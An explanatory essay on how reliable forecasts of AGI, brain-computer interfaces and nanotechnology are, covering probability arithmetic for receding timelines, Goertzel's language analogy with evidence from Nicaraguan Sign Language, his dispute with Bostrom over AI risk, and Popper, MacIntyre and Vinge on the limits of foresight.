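# How far forecasts of AGI, brain-computer interfaces and nanotechnology can be trusted

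## What is being forecast, and how to read "five to thirty years"

Scientists, futurists and governments have been forecasting artificial general intelligence, brain-computer interfaces and molecular nanotechnology for decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects by machines that place atoms or molecules exactly. Forecasters have tended to put the full form of all three about five to thirty years away. Some add that people today can no more foresee the effects than early humans could foresee what language would lead to. Readers can't judge either claim without knowing what was being forecast, which is often unclear.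 In each field, a modest version of the technology already exists, while forecasters still place a more ambitious version in the future.

### The modest and the ambitious versions

AI systems that do many different tasks are already in everyday use. AGI would be more capable, but forecasters disagree about how much more. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as having at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing and measures them with tests adapted from those made for people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The scores are old now, but the unevenness matters for reading forecasts, because a system can be far better than most people at some things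 and still fail a definition that requires all ten abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, builds on the company's earlier view that intelligence is a continuous quantity with many dimensions and that a system should be both highly capable and highly general. On that view, AGI has no single arrival date unless someone chooses a threshold.

The line is easier to see with BCIs. The US Government Accountability Office's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes systems, implanted in the brain or worn on the head, that let people control computers or robots with brain signals. At the time, people with severe disabilities were using them to communicate and move robotic limbs, but only in clinical trials. China has since approved NEO, an implant for people with paralysis, which was the first BCI any country had cleared for commercial use, according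 to BrainFacts' *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (2026).

The more ambitious kind of BCI would extend a healthy mind. In an earlier brief, GAO analysts gave the example of a soldier who flies a drone hands-free. That is only a new way to steer a machine, whereas other forecasters mean extra memory or faster thought. Neuralink, an American implant maker, includes both medical and ambitious uses in its mission, which is to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow". The company is recruiting people with quadriplegia for a trial of the medical use, but there is no date for the more ambitious one.

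"Nanotechnology" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. The US government's definition, which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reproduces, covers the control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That includes carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, in which DNA assembles itself into a designed shape. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler instead used the word for tiny "assemblers" that bond atoms into stable patterns of the designer's choosing. He later developed a more technical version, atomically precise manufacturing, which left out the idea of an assembler that can make anything. He estimated that a factory of this kind could build a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and that a set of them could double itself about as fast.

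The Foresight Institute still uses "nanotechnology" in this original sense, but the funding went to nanotechnology in the broad sense. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, noted that the 2015 US federal budget gave nanotechnology more than $1.5 billion, while nobody ran a focused programme to develop atomically precise manufacturing. It found no scientific consensus that such manufacturing is possible even in principle, and Drexler's public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley did not produce one. A forecast that "nanotechnology will be everywhere by 2025" is therefore true if it refers to materials, but false if it refers to assemblers.

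### Why forecasters group them

The grouping goes back largely to *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 US report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge and sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Roco and Bainbridge joined nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science into one programme, arguing that matter has the same building blocks at the nanometre scale in a chip as in a nerve cell, so tools from one field will serve the others. They thought society could address many of the report's visions within twenty years if it made the right decisions and investments.

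Other forecasters tied the technologies together more tightly. In 2006 Patrick Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced magazine readers to an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected nanotechnology's effects to be widespread by the mid to late 2020s. Kurzweil wrote that by about 2030 nanoscale robots in the brain would link it to machine intelligence, and that at the end of the 2030s AI would begin to overtake people. Because the robots are the brain interface in this forecast, a single delay in developing them would produce two missed dates. Kurzweil's hits and misses are therefore not independent trials.

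### When it comes and what it does

An arrival forecast predicts when a technology will exist, and an effects forecast predicts what it will do to people and societies. Forecasters often make both without separating them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief executive of SingularityNET, told Big Think that human-level AGI might be "decades rather than years" away, which is a loose arrival forecast. He then forecast its effects, saying that the system could rewrite its own mind and grow more intelligent day by day, that people would not need to work for a living if it were well disposed towards them, and that some might upgrade themselves into "realms of experience that we cannot now conceive". Goertzel could be right about the timing and wrong about the effects, or the reverse.

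A forecast can also describe a technology's effects without saying when or whether it will arrive. Open Philanthropy's researchers thought that atomically precise manufacturing, if anyone developed it, would probably cut costs radically and make weapons much easier to produce.

Some definitions mix the two questions. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a date for "transformative AI", by which he meant AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling scientific progress. Deciding whether that has arrived requires judging how large its effects could be. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition. Their score measures cognitive ability and does not directly predict automation or how AI spreads through the economy, so AGI in their sense could exist for some time before most workplaces changed.

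Ord's median date was 2038, meaning that he gave a 50% chance that the event would have happened by then. He also said that he could not rule it out within nine months, which is consistent with that date because a median leaves half of the probability for earlier dates. The mode, the single most likely date, can differ from the median. For example, an email may be most likely to be answered in the first hour, even if half of all answers take more than a day.

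Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance for deciding whether it came true. "A national regulator will approve a BCI for commercial use by the end of 2026" contains such a rule, and NEO's approval met it. But two people could watch the same soldier fly the same drone and disagree about whether "BCIs will extend the mind by 2030" had come true. Even a careful definition can leave a gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves open whether a system that performs only when a person prompts it should count.

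### What the range commits a forecaster to

"Five to thirty years" means little until it has probabilities attached. Suppose it means a 10% chance that the technology arrives before year 5 and a 10% chance that it arrives after year 30. A lognormal curve is a reasonable way to spread the remaining probability, since it is often suited to waiting times. On this curve, the wait is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. The median is then the same multiple of 5 as 30 is of the median, which makes it the square root of 5 × 30, or about 12 years. People often misread the range as having its median at the halfway point, 17.5 years. The mode, or single most likely arrival time, is about seven and a half years.

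If ten years pass with no sign of the technology, the forecaster should not be very surprised, because the curve gave that a 61% chance. The new median is the point at which half of that 61%, or about 31%, remains. The curve reaches that point at year 17.4, so the new median is about 7 years after year 10. The same calculation works for any other wait.

| Years passed without the event | Chance the curve gave to this | New median, counted from the start | Median wait still to come |
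|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | year 12.2 | 12.2 years |
| 5 | 90% | year 13.4 | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 61% | year 17.4 | 7.4 years |
| 20 | 24% | year 27.8 | 7.8 years |
| 30 | 10% | year 38.7 | 8.7 years |

From year 5 to year 30, then, a forecaster who never changes the curve and calculates correctly will keep saying that the technology is seven to nine years away. A receding date is therefore not by itself proof of a bad forecast, though to outsiders it looks like the old joke about inventions that always stay the same distance away.

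The result depends on the long tail. Someone waiting for an email should expect a longer remaining wait as time passes, because the reply may be one of the slow ones. Someone waiting for a train with a timetable should expect it sooner with every minute. If the forecast were a symmetrical bell curve with the same 10% limits, the median remaining wait would shrink from 17.5 years at the start to about 10 after ten years and 3.5 after thirty. A new technology seems closer to the email, because nobody has a timetable for it, but that is a judgement and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

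The lognormal curve also assumes that the event eventually happens, which is in doubt for molecular nanotechnology. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied searches and waits that may be fruitless. In an invented example, a technology has a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next four decades and a 20% chance of never arriving. After one empty decade, the chance that it will ever come drops from 80% to 75%, while the chance that it comes in the next decade rises from 20% to 25%. After three empty decades, both are 50%. An enthusiast who grows more hopeful about the coming decade and a sceptic who grows more doubtful that the technology will ever come may therefore both be handling the evidence properly.

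### What would count against a forecast

The simplest warning sign is a forecaster who repeats the range word for word. If ten years pass without the technology arriving, the 10% limits of the original curve lie about 1 year and 26 years ahead, rather than five and thirty. Repeating "five to thirty" makes the median date ten years later, while the original curve makes it only five years later. There may be a good reason for the extra delay, such as an obstacle that nobody knew about, but the forecaster has to give one, because the passage of time alone doesn't justify it.

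Years without an arrival are also evidence against a forecast if a rival forecast gave them a higher probability. A sceptic might give a 5% chance of arrival within ten years and 15% within thirty. Ten years without an arrival would then have a probability of 95% on the sceptic's view and 61% on the five-to-thirty curve, so they would favour the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. Thirty such years would favour the sceptic by 8.5 to 1. Wide forecasts therefore take a long time to test.

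A wide range may be worth that drawback. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that a wide spread of dates is the correct response to lasting disagreement among experts on AI. Someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see things more clearly, when that happens about half the time. A forecaster who names a narrow range takes the opposite risk and can be proved wrong quickly. If the range is two years wide and the event still hasn't happened five years after it ended, calculations about long tails can't defend the forecast.

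A forecaster's ranges are easier to judge from many forecasts than from one. Of ten independent forecasts on the five-to-thirty curve, about one should run past year 30. Three or more would do so 7% of the time, and four or more only about 1% of the time. If four or more do, the forecaster's ranges are almost certainly too early or too narrow. These odds don't apply to forecasts that depend on one another, like Kurzweil's, because they can all miss for the same reason.

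Forecasts with conditions attached are harder to score. Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, told Open Philanthropy's researchers around 2015 that atomically precise manufacturing capable of changing society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to go about it. That decade is over, but if the investment and agreement never came, the missed date is little evidence about whether the two men were right about the engineering. The conditions also made the forecast of little use to anyone who wanted to know what would happen by 2025.

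In such cases the better test is whether the forecaster named steps along the way. In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that electronics had already shrunk below 100 nanometres, but not yet in structures that could assemble other structures like themselves. He called building such structures an essential step before nanotechnology could reach its promised potential. Each year that passes without them counts against his dates for the 2020s and 2030s, even if circuits keep shrinking.

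## Language: the analogy with early humans

Goertzel, the AI researcher, compared people today with the first speakers in his talk for Big Think, which was about whether superhuman AI might kill everyone. The early humans who created language to talk about "the moose they had just killed" did not, he said, envision Facebook, differential calculus or the rapper MC Hammer. The people who took up farming likewise had no idea that it would lead to cities and space flight. He thinks humanity is in the same situation with superhuman AI. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

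1. The first speakers used language for simple purposes and did not envision calculus or Facebook.
2. Language nevertheless made calculus and Facebook possible.
3. People today stand to superhuman AI as the first speakers stood to language.
4. So people today cannot foresee what superhuman AI will lead to.

Few people would dispute that language made calculus possible or that no early human foresaw calculus. But Goertzel moves from what the first speakers "did not envision" to what they "couldn't have ever foreseen", which is a different claim. If none of them tried to forecast the effects of language, we can't infer from their silence how well they would have done.

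His examples are also very specific. One of the first people to speak could not have imagined Facebook, but might still have guessed that people who can talk will plan hunts, teach their children, gossip and lie. The guess about gossip would have covered a good deal of what happens on Facebook. Most people who ask what AGI will do want to know about jobs, wars and who will be in charge, and would be content with an equally general answer.

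The conclusion is about effects, not dates. In an earlier talk, Goertzel (2007) said that it is generally "a lot easier to predict what will happen than predict when it will happen", and gave the example of Microsoft, which could not tell how long the next version of Windows would take. He went on to discuss how someone would build a general intelligence, by imitating the brain or by computer science, and not what it would do to society. His remark seems to conflict with the moose example, but the two are consistent if it is easiest to forecast that a machine will exist, harder to forecast when, and hardest to forecast what will follow.

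### Was there a first speaker?

Goertzel's scene depends on someone having language for the first time and being able to wonder what would come of it. Researchers disagree about whether such a person ever existed.

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky think that the core of language appeared suddenly. They reduce grammar to one operation, Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them. Merge can join "the" to "book", then join "bought" to the result, and so on without limit. In *All or nothing* (2019), they argue that this operation has no simpler parts that could have evolved first, so it must have arrived in a single step, although many other steps came before it. In an earlier book they had attributed Merge to one genetic mutation in one individual, as their critics Martins and Boeckx (2019) explain in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*.

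On that account, the first person with language had nobody to talk to. Berwick and Chomsky accept this because they think language was useful at first for private thought and communication was secondary, so the conversation about the moose would have come later.

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, granted Berwick and Chomsky their assumptions and calculated how probable the single mutation was. They multiplied the chance that a mutation of a given benefit occurs by the chance that it then spreads to everyone. If carriers have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other people, then in the simplest version of the model, with a population of thousands, the mutation spreads from one carrier to everyone with a probability of about 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)). A mutation that doubles the number of offspring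 (s = 1) succeeds about 49% of the time, while one that adds 1% succeeds about 1% of the time. But enormously useful mutations are so rare that the most likely history is a medium number of mutations with medium effects.

Most recent work leans the same way. In *What enables human language* (2025), Arnon, Carmel and colleagues call explanations with a single cause "untenable in light of modern biology". They think several abilities with separate histories came together, probably over hundreds of thousands of years and perhaps millions. One of their examples is the gene FOXP2. Damage to it disturbs speech in people, but birds, reptiles and fish also have versions of it, and young zebra finches learn their songs badly when researchers reduce its activity. According to *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language* (2026), however, a list of abilities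 does not explain how they came to work together. Still, if language did develop gradually, probably no generation had it while their parents had none, and nobody was ever in the position Goertzel describes.

The date is a little firmer. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, compared 15 genetic studies of the first lasting split in the human population, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. The typical estimate was about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. All the descendants on both sides have full language, so the researchers conclude that the capacity for it must be at least that old. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) attributes a date of about 80,000 years ago to supporters of a sudden origin, which is too late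 if Miyagawa and colleagues are right. Their conclusion holds only if the capacity did not arise on one side after the split and reach the other through interbreeding. They don't claim to settle whether language came suddenly or gradually.

If people first spoke roughly 135,000 years ago and a generation is 25 to 30 years, calculus and Facebook came about five thousand generations after the first speakers. A forecast of AGI's effects over its first thirty years looks about one generation ahead. It is odd to judge forecasts of the next few decades by early humans' failure to foresee developments so much further in their future.

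The earliest known effects of language may also have been slow to appear. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language triggered the regular use of pigments, shell ornaments and engraved patterns around 100,000 years ago, at least 35,000 years after humans had the capacity for language. Some archaeologists think these habits built up gradually instead, without a trigger. On either view, a first speaker who expected life to go on much as before would have been right for a very long time.

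### A new language in Managua

Nobody recorded how language began, but researchers have watched a new one form. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another, and most used gestures they had worked out with their hearing families. A school in Managua then brought them together. It had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (2024). The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, with limited success. The children signed to each other outside class, and *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025) describes how they settled on shared signs in places like the school bus and the playground. Their signing became Nicaraguan Sign Language, which neither the teachers nor the pupils had set out to create.

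The first pupils did not create the whole language, either. *The emergence of temporal language in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker, 2016) compared three groups of signers who had joined the community one after another. All three could describe events in a simple sequence, but only the second and third could reliably convey more complicated timing, which English expresses with words like "while" and "before". In a task that needed no language, signers could tell the different kinds of event apart, so the first group seem to have had the ideas before they had a way to express them.

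This supports Goertzel up to a point. A ten-year-old in the playground in 1980 was helping to found a language and could hardly have known what grammar younger children would add to it. But the changes took decades rather than millennia, so outsiders could record them and look for patterns. For example, early signers typically described a ball bouncing down a hill with one gesture that showed both the bounce and the direction, while later signers typically used a separate gesture for each. Arnon and colleagues report that silent gestures change in much the same way in laboratory experiments where each participant learns from the one before.

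A linguist who knows this can make the modest forecast that later learners of the next new sign language will break its whole gestures into parts they can recombine. The forecast might fail if the language arises in different conditions. Cena, another new sign language, arose in a single Brazilian village where deaf and hearing people live close together, which could make it develop differently. The forecast also covers only grammar, not what people will do with the language. Still, the linguist can foresee more than the children could have, because the linguist has records of other languages to compare.

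Unlike early humans, the Nicaraguan pupils had modern brains and lived among people who already had a language. Their case is therefore better evidence about how a language grows once people are ready for it than about how they became ready.

### What the first speakers lacked

Forecasters today have several advantages over the first speakers. The most obvious is that companies and laboratories are trying to build AGI and brain implants, whereas nobody planned language. Other people can study their aims, budgets, designs and prototypes before the product exists. A plan doesn't guarantee the result, as the teachers in Managua found, but it gives forecasters a starting point.

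The first speakers also had no science, no written records and, as far as anyone can tell, no practice of forecasting. They could not look up how earlier inventions had turned out, or write down a guess and check it later. Their failure to foresee calculus is therefore weak evidence about how well people who can do these things can forecast. Better evidence would come from surviving forecasts by inventors and scientists about what a new technology would do.

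Language spread and developed over many generations, so each generation had to cope with only a small part of the change. If AGI changes society within a few decades, forecasters won't have to look as far ahead, which makes Goertzel's claim of ignorance less convincing. But everyone will also have less time to correct mistakes, which makes the story of language less reassuring.

These differences all concern how much evidence a forecaster has. Karl Popper, Alasdair MacIntyre and Vernor Vinge each argued for the stronger claim that some effects are impossible to foresee even in principle, and these differences don't rebut that claim.

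### When the technology changes the forecaster

A defender of the analogy might reply that records and science are not enough, because language changed the minds of the people who used it. Someone trying to foresee its effects would have lacked some of the abilities that produced them. The same could be true of an implant that alters thought, or of an AI that thinks in ways people can't follow.

Some evidence from Nicaragua suggests that a new language can do this. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers for two years and tested whether they understood that another person can believe something false. The test, as described in Scientific American, used pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, the other moves the toy, and the signer chooses the picture that shows where the first boy will look when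 he comes back. Adults who had grown up with the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false beliefs. Signers whose language developed during the two years also got better at the test.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a shared language and relied on their own gestures. They did as well as other Nicaraguans at judging what another person could see, but worse at judging what another person wrongly believed, even though the tasks required minimal language. Hearing adults with hardly any schooling outperformed them, which suggests that a lack of education was not the whole explanation.

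The groups are small, and the tests may miss some understanding. Toddlers can look towards the right place before they can give the right answer, and The Transmitter pointed out that nobody had tried such an eye-movement test with the Nicaraguan signers. But if the results are right, they support the reply to some extent. A person who cannot easily think about false beliefs would have trouble foreseeing propaganda, which is one of the effects of language.

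The reply still doesn't show that today's forecasters are ignorant of everything. The four adults lacked one ability but had others, so they would have been able to make some forecasts and poor at making others. They also lacked an ability that nearly all adults have, which is different from lacking one that nobody has yet. The reply raises a serious worry about forecasts for an implant that gives people new kinds of thought. It matters much less for an AI system that does existing office work more cheaply, since foreseeing who might lose a job doesn't require a new kind of mind.

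### From not knowing to going ahead

Goertzel argues from the analogy that humanity got where it is by doing "amazing new things that we didn't fully understand", and he expects it to carry on doing so. He thinks nobody could stop AI development in practice, because if the United States banned it, China would continue, and if both banned it, people elsewhere would take over. But he thinks people can steer it, and he would rather they did so through open-source projects than leave it to companies whose main aim is to make money for shareholders.

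Goertzel had made the same case at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. In it, an imaginary Joe Caveman warns his friends that farming could kill everybody. Goertzel writes that Joe might have been right that it was possible, but that humanity did not get beyond apehood by being cautious. He similarly answers the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued for halting dangerous technologies until people understood them better, by saying that the human race has never known what was going on.

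That may describe a habit accurately, but it doesn't show that the habit is safe. Goertzel admits that language or civilisation could have led to everyone's death. If either had, nobody would be here to draw the opposite lesson. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten great inventions had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. People would survive all ten about 35% of the time. The survivors would look back on an unbroken run of success, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless, so the run is weak evidence about the risk. Farming is also a poor test of a danger to everyone, because it spread slowly, and a disaster among the first farmers would have left hunters elsewhere alive.

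Goertzel objects that the tone of Bostrom's book suggests disaster is probable, while its careful arguments show only that disaster can't be ruled out. One of those arguments rests on the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel answers that many things are possible in principle, and that nobody worries about a person's head reassembling itself into a three-headed robotic chicken even though the laws of thermodynamics allow it.

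Bostrom also argued that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would seek certain things, such as resources, because these help with a wide range of goals. Goertzel asks whether "broad" means 90% of agents or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to put a number on it. He adds that engineers will build a mind and teach it rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and he thinks this makes it less likely to be indifferent to people.

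Goertzel is right that a bad outcome doesn't become probable just because nobody can rule it out, but it is less clear that Bostrom made this mistake. Goertzel concedes that Bostrom never says outright in the book that ordinary AGI development would probably kill everyone. He infers the view from the book's emphasis and from a chapter title, "Is the default outcome doom?" The point about resources is also more than a bare possibility, because it gives a reason why an AI with no ill will might still harm people. Being built and taught by humans might prevent that, but Goertzel gives no evidence of how often it would. The case for caution also may not need disaster to be likely. As Goertzel acknowledges, Bostrom could say that the stakes justify extreme measures even if the probability is fairly low.

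The demand for numbers is awkward for Goertzel too. He thinks the odds of AGI killing everyone "are not that high" and the odds of it protecting people from terrorists with other advanced weapons are "pretty high". He openly says these are personal estimates. But he also told Big Think that "we fundamentally don't know what a superhuman AI is going to do", and if that is true, he doesn't know that it will protect anyone.

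Complete ignorance would support neither going ahead nor holding back. Going ahead is the better choice if the chance of a good outcome multiplied by its value is greater than the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its harm. A person who knows nothing about any of these quantities cannot say which product is larger. In his review, Goertzel contrasts the precautionary principle, which calls for protection once scientists find a plausible risk, with the writer Max More's "proactionary principle", which calls for weighing the harm a restriction would do and the opportunities it would close off. People need at least a rough forecast of the effects to apply either principle, so neither rule solves the problem.

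The case for caution is stronger if people expect to learn something by waiting and a mistake would be permanent, as extinction would be. People who delay AGI can still build it later. The case for going ahead is stronger if waiting is dangerous or impossible, as Goertzel argues it is. He says that other technologies are putting more destructive power into the hands of fewer people, that AGI could help guard against them, and that stopping all of this research would take something like a global police state. These points are reasonable to consider, but each is a forecast about what technologies or governments will do. If people today knew as little about the future as the first speakers did, Goertzel would have no grounds for these forecasts.

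## Arguments that some effects cannot be foreseen even in principle

Karl Popper, Alasdair MacIntyre and Vernor Vinge each argued that even a forecaster with perfect records and plenty of practice could not foresee some of the future. Popper and MacIntyre, both philosophers, argued on logical grounds that no one can describe a future discovery, because describing it would mean it had already been made. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that the human mind is too limited to model what a much greater mind would do.

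### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Popper was attacking "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws of history and to predict from them where societies must go. One of his examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. Popper had the main arguments by 1935, but he later said they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the argument in five steps, which come to this:

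1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which an article on Mises Wire explains by pointing to a contradiction. If a chemist in 1957 could predict exactly what chemists would discover in 1967, the chemist would already know it in 1957, so it would not be a discovery of 1967.

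Popper thought this argument convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. In 1982 he published a formal proof in *The Open Universe*, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, to predict its own answer, a machine would have to finish the calculation before it had finished it. A faster machine might predict the first machine's answer from outside, but then nobody would have predicted the faster machine's own results. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies of scientists.

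The contradiction arises only if the forecaster claims to know what the discovery will be. Researchers who start a drug trial don't know whether the drug works, but they know what they are testing and roughly when they will have the result. They can also put a probability on each possible result. Suppose they think the drug has a 30% chance of working, and that deaths from the disease have an 80% chance of halving within ten years if it works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that deaths will halve is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. The researchers can make this forecast about an effect of future knowledge without knowing the trial's result in advance.

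The calculation does need a list of possible discoveries, and some discoveries occur to nobody in advance. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives antibiotics as an example of new knowledge that changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. This is only partly right, because in the first decade of the twentieth century the German scientist Paul Ehrlich was already looking for chemicals that would kill germs without harming the patient, and his laboratory found one for syphilis in 1909. A doctor in 1910 could reasonably have expected more such drugs, and fewer deaths from infection as a result, but could not have known that one of them would come from a mould.

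McDonough's other main example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. McDonough says the prediction failed because Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. But Malthus only needed to allow for a fair chance that farmers would learn something useful. His forecast failed because it didn't allow for such discoveries, which doesn't show that forecasters can't allow for them.

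McDonough thinks Marx's problem was different and even more striking. By publishing his account of what was wrong with capitalism, Marx told capitalists what they had to change to avoid a revolution. Forecasts of AI could also help prevent what they predict, since a government that believes a forecast of mass unemployment may act to stop it.

This makes forecasting harder but not always impossible. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster who knows how voters will react to a forecast can allow for it. Suppose some voters stay at home when they think their candidate is safe, so that publishing a forecast of *p*% gives the candidate 60 − 0.2*p*% of the vote. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because it would produce a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would be right. The forecaster has to know the formula, though, and nobody could have known how factory owners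 would react to Marx over the following century.

Popper accepted that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and he said his argument ruled out historical prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge influences events. Its force therefore depends on how much a forecast relies on future discoveries. Forecasting the world twenty years after AGI requires guessing many of them, because one purpose of AGI would be to make discoveries, while forecasting that a brain implant will let more paralysed people type requires guessing few. Of the three technologies, AGI is therefore the one whose forecasts Popper's argument weakens most.

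### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre had attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) he turned the idea into a story. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, about rims, spokes, hubs and axles, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel in the next ten years, because it has just happened. The argument behind the story is:

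1. To predict an invention, a person must say what the invention is.
2. To say what a radically new invention is amounts to inventing it.
3. So nobody can predict a radically new invention.

MacIntyre meant this to cover only inventions and discoveries that require a radically new concept. People who already have carts can predict bigger carts.

Even so, the wheel is an awkward example for step 2. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, David Anthony says that carpentry probably held up the invention until about 3500 BC. The holes and axles had to fit closely, which took metal tools, and cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. Anthony also thinks nobody could have developed the wheel and axle in stages, because the parts are no use until they all work together. A villager who described a wheel perfectly in 5000 BC would still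 have lacked the tools to make one. If the villager had predicted that someone would one day make a wheel, that would have been a real forecast, and it would have taken about 1,500 years to come true.

AGI, brain implants that extend the mind and molecular nanotechnology are like the villager's wheel, because people have described them for decades but nobody has built the ambitious versions. MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts of when they will arrive, though those forecasts may have other faults.

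Step 1 is doubtful too, because people can describe an invention by what it does. The villager might have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them, without knowing what it would look like. The statistician I. J. Good did this for AI in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his forecast made sense and people could check it.

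The argument is stronger for effects than for inventions, because effects build on one another. When the first coins appeared, an observer could have guessed that trade would get easier and that rulers would be tempted to cheat on the metal content. Hardly anyone could have predicted that central banks would one day raise interest rates to bring down inflation. That prediction required the ideas of a central bank, an interest rate set by policy and a measured rate of inflation, each of which people developed only after long experience with earlier kinds of money. Forecasts that reach further ahead depend on more ideas that nobody has yet, so they have to be vaguer.

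### Vinge and greater minds

Vinge's argument is about the forecaster's own mind. He set it out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The steps are roughly these:

1. Technology will soon create intelligence greater than any human's. This could happen through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through very close links between people and computers, or through biology.
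2. Greater intelligence will speed up progress, partly by creating still greater intelligence in less and less time.
3. The change will be as large as the one from animals to humans. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Faster machines will widen the gap again.
4. Past that point, human models of the world will stop working.

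Vinge called this point the Singularity. He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a simple, smooth model breaks down. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and later agreed that the word misleads people about this.

The fourth step depends on what kind of greater mind arrives. Vinge called a mind that is like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman". Such a mind might do a century of engineering in a month. That would upset everyone's timetable, but people might still understand the engineering. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be different in kind, though he found it hard to say how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If it wouldn't, speed alone doesn't produce a mind that people cannot follow, and a forecaster who expects only faster thinking has much less reason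 to give up on forecasting.

### Where Vinge's dates stand

A friend had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had already been claiming for thirty years that AI was thirty years away. So he also gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's looser statement, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, reached its deadline in March 2023. AI systems now outdo leading experts at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, but no system outdoes people at everything, and the runaway progress that Vinge expected to follow has not happened. As of December 2026, his forecast has not come true, but it has not failed either, because its window runs to 2030.

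Vinge did not attach a probability to "surprised", but suppose he meant a 10% chance that the event would come before the window and a 10% chance that it would come after. On the same kind of lognormal curve as for the five-to-thirty forecasts, the median date was 2014, and the chance that the event would not happen by December 2026 was about 15%. If it has not happened by then, the curve gives about a one in three chance that it will happen by the end of 2030. What AI systems can do today is much better evidence for a forecast than a curve based on what was known in 1993. The calculation only shows that the event is late by Vinge's standard, but not so late that he was clearly wrong.

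Vinge also described signs that would show whether the Singularity was coming. If it was not, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate such complex design work. The clock speeds of single processors did stall at about that time, but total computing power kept growing. In his 1998 replies to critics, he added that he would bet against the Singularity if engineers went on writing software step by step. He thought it was probably on its way if the most powerful systems began to look more like animals than machines, with unpredictable behaviour that nobody had spelled out. He thought this might happen in ten or fifteen years.

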